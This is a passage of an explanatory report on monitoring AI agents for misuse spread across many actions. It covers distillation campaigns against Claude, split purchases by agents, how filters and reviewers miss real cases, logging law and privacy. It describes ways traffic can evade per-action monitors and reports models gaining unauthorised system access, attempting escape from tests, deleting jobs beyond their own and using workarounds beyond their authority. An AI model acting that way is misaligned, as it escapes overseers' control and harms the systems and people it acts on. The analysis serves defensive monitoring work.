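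In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations in a joint advisory about "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" by Chinese companies. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the advisory named six companies, including the three that Anthropic had accused.

In its September report, Anthropic attributed to Alibaba a campaign of more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, the largest it had ever measured. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 each. A limit on each account's daily volume could flag that without comparing accounts.

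The other campaign was much less conspicuous. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six requests per account per day. Real people had written these requests for their own purposes. Khilar considers forwarding the hardest case because the traffic may match that of ordinary users exactly, in which case the α/π bound would apply to a monitor that reads only requests. Nobody has tested whether it does, and an account that mixes many people's conversations might still look odd. Anthropic did find the campaign, and says it uses metadata to identify accounts connected to resellers.

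### Remedies outside the requests

Both limits come from missing information, so a remedy has to supply new evidence or make the collected answers less useful. Sun and colleagues name several remedies of each kind but did not test them.

Reliable identity checks would help a monitor most directly, because the monitor could then add up everything one person had received. But the checks would not show who shares answers with whom, so three verified people working together would recreate the original problem. The main benefit is that each additional identity becomes harder to obtain. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse, such as resale of Claude, and bans accounts that fail to do so. This spares most customers the intrusion, but it works only if the account has already attracted attention.

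Scoped authorisation means giving someone a capability only for an approved purpose. A service might supply piece A only to security firms that have registered the client they are working for. Restricting the piece that is least in demand would inconvenience the fewest people. Many innocent users would have to complete paperwork instead of being refused, but a student or hobbyist may have no organisation to vouch for them. The service also has to know about the dangerous combination in advance.

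With delayed verification, the service waits for independent evidence before it releases the next answer or lets an action take effect. The purchasing company could hold a second order until somebody confirmed what the first part was for. The delay helps only if it produces new evidence. Delayed verification suits purchases better than conversations, because a chat service can't take back an answer and its users expect a reply within seconds.

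Finally, a service can control how people use its outputs. If it runs the code itself instead of handing it over, users have to combine the pieces where a monitor can examine them. Claude now provides a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text to make copying less rewarding. Anthropic found that some developers still recovered the full reasoning, and it has added further protections. This approach doesn't require identifying anyone, but honest customers lose the full reasoning too.

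Khilar proposes gathering new evidence through an experiment in which the service slows down a suspicious group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks and checks whether the work moves to other accounts. In simulations, the experiment detected every campaign that shifted its work, as long as some of the campaign's accounts were outside the suspicious group. But it also flagged 82% to 98% of innocent teams that shared a work queue, and it took twelve weeks. It seems more useful for confirming a serious suspicion than for routine monitoring.

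### A company's own agents

A company that runs its own agents has much of the information that a public service lacks. It issues the agents' accounts, so it can record which employee started each task. It can also log which agent or person received each output. Sun and colleagues explicitly exclude such evidence from their proof. If three purchasing agents each order one part of a computer system, the company can learn from its logs that the same employee instructed all three, and from delivery records that the parts went to the same desk.

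The company has this advantage only if it keeps those records. If all its agents share one login, or pass work to each other through an unlogged channel, it cannot tell one plan from several unrelated tasks. Each agent should therefore have its own credentials, and its log entries should name the employee who requested the task.

Even complete logs record only what happens on the company's systems. Three employees could each ask an agent for a harmless part of a confidential plan, then put the parts together in person. When an agent answers questions from the public, the company is dealing with strangers, just as any public AI service is.

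Good records don't always reveal intent either. Suppose departments often order matching computer parts for separate machines, and the records of these orders look exactly like those of a deliberate split. Khilar's bound then applies even though the company knows who placed every order. If such innocent orders occur in half of all months, a monitor allowed to raise false alarms in at most 1% of months will catch at most 2% of the splits. A limit on the total, regardless of the buyer's purpose, avoids this problem because the monitor no longer has to distinguish innocent orders from a split.

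## Responding when no single action was wrong

A company that limits total spending still has to decide what happens when its purchasing agent reaches the limit. Suppose the agent has bought one computer part for $9,400 and now orders a second for $9,300. Blocking the second order may stop a split purchase or just delay somebody's work.

### Five responses to the second order

The simplest response is to refuse the order that would take the total past the limit. This works even when no manager is available, but it may leave the company with a part that is useless by itself, and an employee with an innocent order gets the same refusal.

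Holding the order does less harm when the alarm is wrong, because the order can still go ahead after a manager checks it. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) includes such pauses in its software design, as checkpoints where a run stops until a person gives permission or clarifies the task. The company also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. It could release orders that can be returned and refuse the rest.

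The company could instead lower the agent's limits, which makes sense when the suspicion isn't about one particular order. If many of the agent's orders this month were just under $10,000, the company could require approval for anything above $1,000 until someone has investigated. The agent can keep making small purchases in the meantime. But it could split a purchase into even smaller orders, so the company must keep enforcing the limit on the total.

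Another option is to ask for fresh authorisation when the task changes. In *When One Task Becomes Another*, Soto (2026) argues that an agent can pursue a legitimate goal through workarounds that exceed its authority. Soto proposes that whenever the task changes materially, the surrounding system, not the agent, should decide whether a new action is permitted. If a manager has refused a $28,000 computer system, buying its parts separately is a new task, so the company could stop the agent at the first order. This wouldn't catch an employee who sent the agent three separate requests from the start, because each would be a new task with its own authorisation.

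Finally, the company can let the orders through and cancel or return them later. The table compares the five responses.

| Response | Ordered before it takes effect | Cost if the orders were innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for new authorisation after the manager's refusal | $0 | One extra question |
| Refuse the second order | $9,400 | The buyer has to seek approval and order again |
| Hold the second order | $9,400 | A delay of some hours |
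| Lower the agent's limits after the second order | $18,700 | Many later orders need approval |
| Return all three parts | $28,000 | None, if someone checks before returning them |

A company can also combine responses. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a testing environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Using all three responses is reasonable for an escape attempt, which rarely has an innocent explanation and could damage other people's systems, but it would be excessive for an agent buying a second computer part.

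### Reversibility and delay

The choice between holding an order and returning it later depends mostly on what each would cost. Suppose one alarm in twelve is real, and holding an order costs $120 in the manager's time and the buyer's delay. Holding is worthwhile if letting the order through has a higher expected loss:

`expected loss = chance that the alarm is real × cost of undoing the order`

| Terms of sale | Cost of undoing a $9,300 order | Expected loss | Better response |
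|---|---|---|---|
| No returns | $9,300 | $775 | Hold |
| 15% restocking fee | $1,395 | $116 | About equal |
| Free returns, except $60 for shipping | $60 | $5 | Let it through and check later |

The first row is a worst case because it assumes that the company can't use or resell the part. If a factory is waiting for the part and the delay would cost $1,000, the company should let even that order through. But if the manager refused the whole system an hour earlier, the chance that the alarm is real might be one in two. The expected loss would then be $4,650, and the company should hold the order.

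Returning the parts works only if somebody notices the split in time. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The office of US Rep. Casar wrote in a letter that, by Anthropic's account, the earliest incident went undetected for roughly three months. If a split purchase went unnoticed for that long, a 30-day return period would be long over.

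Some effects can't be reversed. If an agent may both read a confidential file and email outsiders, the company should let it read the file but hold the email, which can't be recalled. Such holds may be rare. According to jc-aiwiki, a third-party wiki, an Anthropic study found that only 0.8% of tool calls on Anthropic's public service were irreversible. But that figure covers individual calls, and actions that are reversible on their own can be hard to undo together. For example, a company can easily return one unopened part, but it can't easily return three parts once its staff have built them into a working system.

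People's preferences depend on similar factors. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, asked 15 people to play the part of a shopper and decide whether an agent should buy an item automatically, ask first or not buy it. The answers depended on the product information, the return policy, the price and the urgency, and the most common answer was to ask first. The study also tested 16 AI models, which often bought the item even after reporting that important information was missing. A company should therefore not let the agent decide when to ask. The study covered only single purchases, so it doesn't show how people would want an agent to handle a growing total.

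### Reviewers' time

Asking a person every time would remove much of the benefit of using an agent. Shimizu and colleagues cite a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% said they would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase by itself.

Suppose a company's agents complete 20,000 runs a day and its monitor has a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The monitor would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and at 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take 25 hours, which is more than three full-time jobs. A team that could review only 50 runs a week would need a false-positive rate below about 0.036%, even if it had no real violations to examine.

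Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes how the company monitors its employees' use of AI agents. According to a shortened version of the description, quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, one model examines the outputs of the most widely used agent software, and another examines a sample of users' requests along with the outputs. About half of the text that agents process in this software reaches the second, fuller monitor, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Further filters and summaries then select the most worrying runs, and researchers read about 50 of them a week. These figures describe the system up to mid-July. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

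The filters cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but thezvi notes that in two of the reported tests they also removed most of the real cases the first stage had caught. A monitor's recall before filtering can therefore overstate the share of real cases that people review. GovAI recommends that companies report both the share of outputs they monitor and the share of simulated attacks that reaches a human reviewer.

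A reviewer can also dismiss a real case. Little research seems to have directly tested whether people who approve agents' actions become careless as requests pile up. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's checks on its training environments, the artificial tasks it uses to train models. Problems accumulated faster than staff could fix them, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. Fatigue may explain the dismissals, but the criteria for dismissing a flag may also have been too loose, and Anthropic is tightening them.

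Reviewers can also make the mistake of judging each action separately, as a per-action monitor does. If a manager receives the second and third orders as separate requests, each may look fine and the manager may approve both. The review screen should show all the related orders as one case, with their total and the manager's earlier refusal. This also reduces the number of cases.

A company can measure its reviewers' recall by adding known violations to their queue. If it plants 5 among each week's 50 cases, it has 50 test cases after ten weeks. If reviewers catch 40 of them, their recall is about 80% on cases of that kind. The test uses a tenth of their time, but without it the company couldn't tell whether a month with few reports had few violations or the reviewers had missed them.

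### What the log must contain

To reconstruct a total, an investigator needs a record of each order's item, amount, supplier and time, the agent that placed it, and the employee who asked for it. The record should also show any approval and the total that the approval covered. The log must include refused and cancelled orders, or another attempt the following week would look like the first.

The company should record each correction as a new entry instead of editing an old one. If it returns a $9,400 part, the return lowers the total but the original order stays in the record. The log also needs to show which rule was in force when the agent placed each order. Otherwise, if the company lowers its limit to $5,000, a later reviewer may think the monitor missed a $9,000 order that was allowed at the time.

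Operators need to save transcripts as well as flags, because flags may not be recorded. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that, for almost a year, switched off some safety filters for outside contractors and stopped the system from recording flags. Anthropic had kept transcripts, so it could search them afterwards with a newer model. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse.

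In another case, an Anthropic agent deleted a large number of computing jobs. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't check because it has no monitoring record.

### Logging and retention law

The EU's AI Act will require logs for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and regulated products. Under *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to a guide from aai-institute.

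These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, and the amending law on EUR-Lex sets two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

Systems in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

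An ordinary purchasing agent is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act. But Annex III of the Act covers AI systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, so a monitor used to judge which employees were splitting purchases might be high-risk.

Article 12 also doesn't guarantee that anyone could work out what the agents' actions added up to. It specifies what logs must contain only for certain biometric systems, and it doesn't require a shared identifier linking entries from different agents. Technical standards may fill in the details. By October 2026, the EU had published only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated that month).

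The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, and it limits how companies keep and combine records about people. A company must collect personal data for a specified purpose and generally may not reuse it for an incompatible one, so an employer that collects expense claims to repay its staff can't assume it may feed those claims into a monitor. A company may keep only the data it needs, and may keep it in a form that identifies people only for as long as necessary. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs doesn't apply where data-protection law requires something different.

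### Profiles of people who did nothing wrong

The main privacy objection is that aggregate monitoring creates detailed profiles of people whom nobody suspects. Suppose a company's agents manage calendars, process expenses and answer questions about leave. Their combined log might show that an employee is away every Thursday afternoon, claims taxi fares to a hospital and has asked about reduced hours. Anyone who read these entries together could guess that the employee is seriously ill, which is the kind of inference behind mosaic theory. Better detection of bad actors doesn't remove this problem, because a monitor still has to store many harmless records in case they matter later.

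Access controls help when the rule is simple. A program can add up orders without showing them to anyone, and a reviewer needs to see only the orders whose total exceeds the limit. The purchasing monitor doesn't need calendars or questions about leave, so the company can keep these out of its log. Access controls help less when a language model reads everything to look for any kind of harm. The company can restrict who sees the model's reports, but the model still combines the sensitive details, and a report may repeat them.

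Keeping records for only a short time limits how much a profile can contain, but it also makes orders placed far apart harder to connect. Anthropic faces a similar trade-off with customers who want it to keep no data. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because it caught several real attacks only by examining many requests over time. A company can reduce this conflict by keeping some details longer than others. For instance, it could delete the text of messages after 30 days but keep the amount, supplier and date of each order for a year.

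Stating a purpose in advance can stop a company from finding new uses for the data. If the stated purpose is to detect purchases that together exceed the approval limit, a manager shouldn't be able to use the log to find out who works slowly. But a purpose such as "security" would permit almost any use. A useful statement names the forbidden total, the records needed to calculate it and the people who may see them. Someone outside the monitoring team should also check that staff use the log only for the stated purpose.

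These protections work well together for a spending cap, which needs few details and has a definite purpose. They are much weaker for a monitor that looks for harmful plans nobody has described in advance, because its operator can't say beforehand which details are unnecessary. The resulting loss of privacy is harder to justify for small purchases than for serious attacks.

### Blocked for a pattern the user cannot see

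An organization might limit its total spending with one supplier. If one department has already bought printers there, the limit may block another department's order for chairs. The person who ordered the chairs knows nothing about the printers and could not have avoided the refusal.

The company can make this fairer by publishing the limit and the period it covers. This does little to help someone evade the limit, because smaller orders still count towards the total. Publishing the details of a suspicion score is riskier, since a user could adjust their behavior just enough to stay below the threshold. In that case, the company could tell the user which of their own actions contributed to the block without disclosing how much each one counted.

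Explaining an aggregate decision can also expose other people's actions. Telling the chair buyer about the printers is probably harmless, but telling one customer that a stranger's requests caused a block could breach the stranger's privacy. The company could state the total and the rule, and let a reviewer with access to the full record handle any appeal. The user would have to trust that reviewer, so the reviewer should not have been involved in the original decision.

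Users should also be able to appeal early enough to affect the decision. In the US seizure cases, the government often took people's money before considering their explanations. Holding an order lets the company ask the user for an explanation first. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. If the reviewer clears the user, the company should restore any limits it lowered and avoid blocking the same innocent pattern again.

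False alarms may also affect some groups more than others. A small office with little storage space may place many small orders, and students who share a network may look like one coordinated user. The company should compare false-positive rates between departments or types of customer, because an overall rate of 0.5% could mean that almost everyone has an occasional delay, or that one office has most of its orders held.
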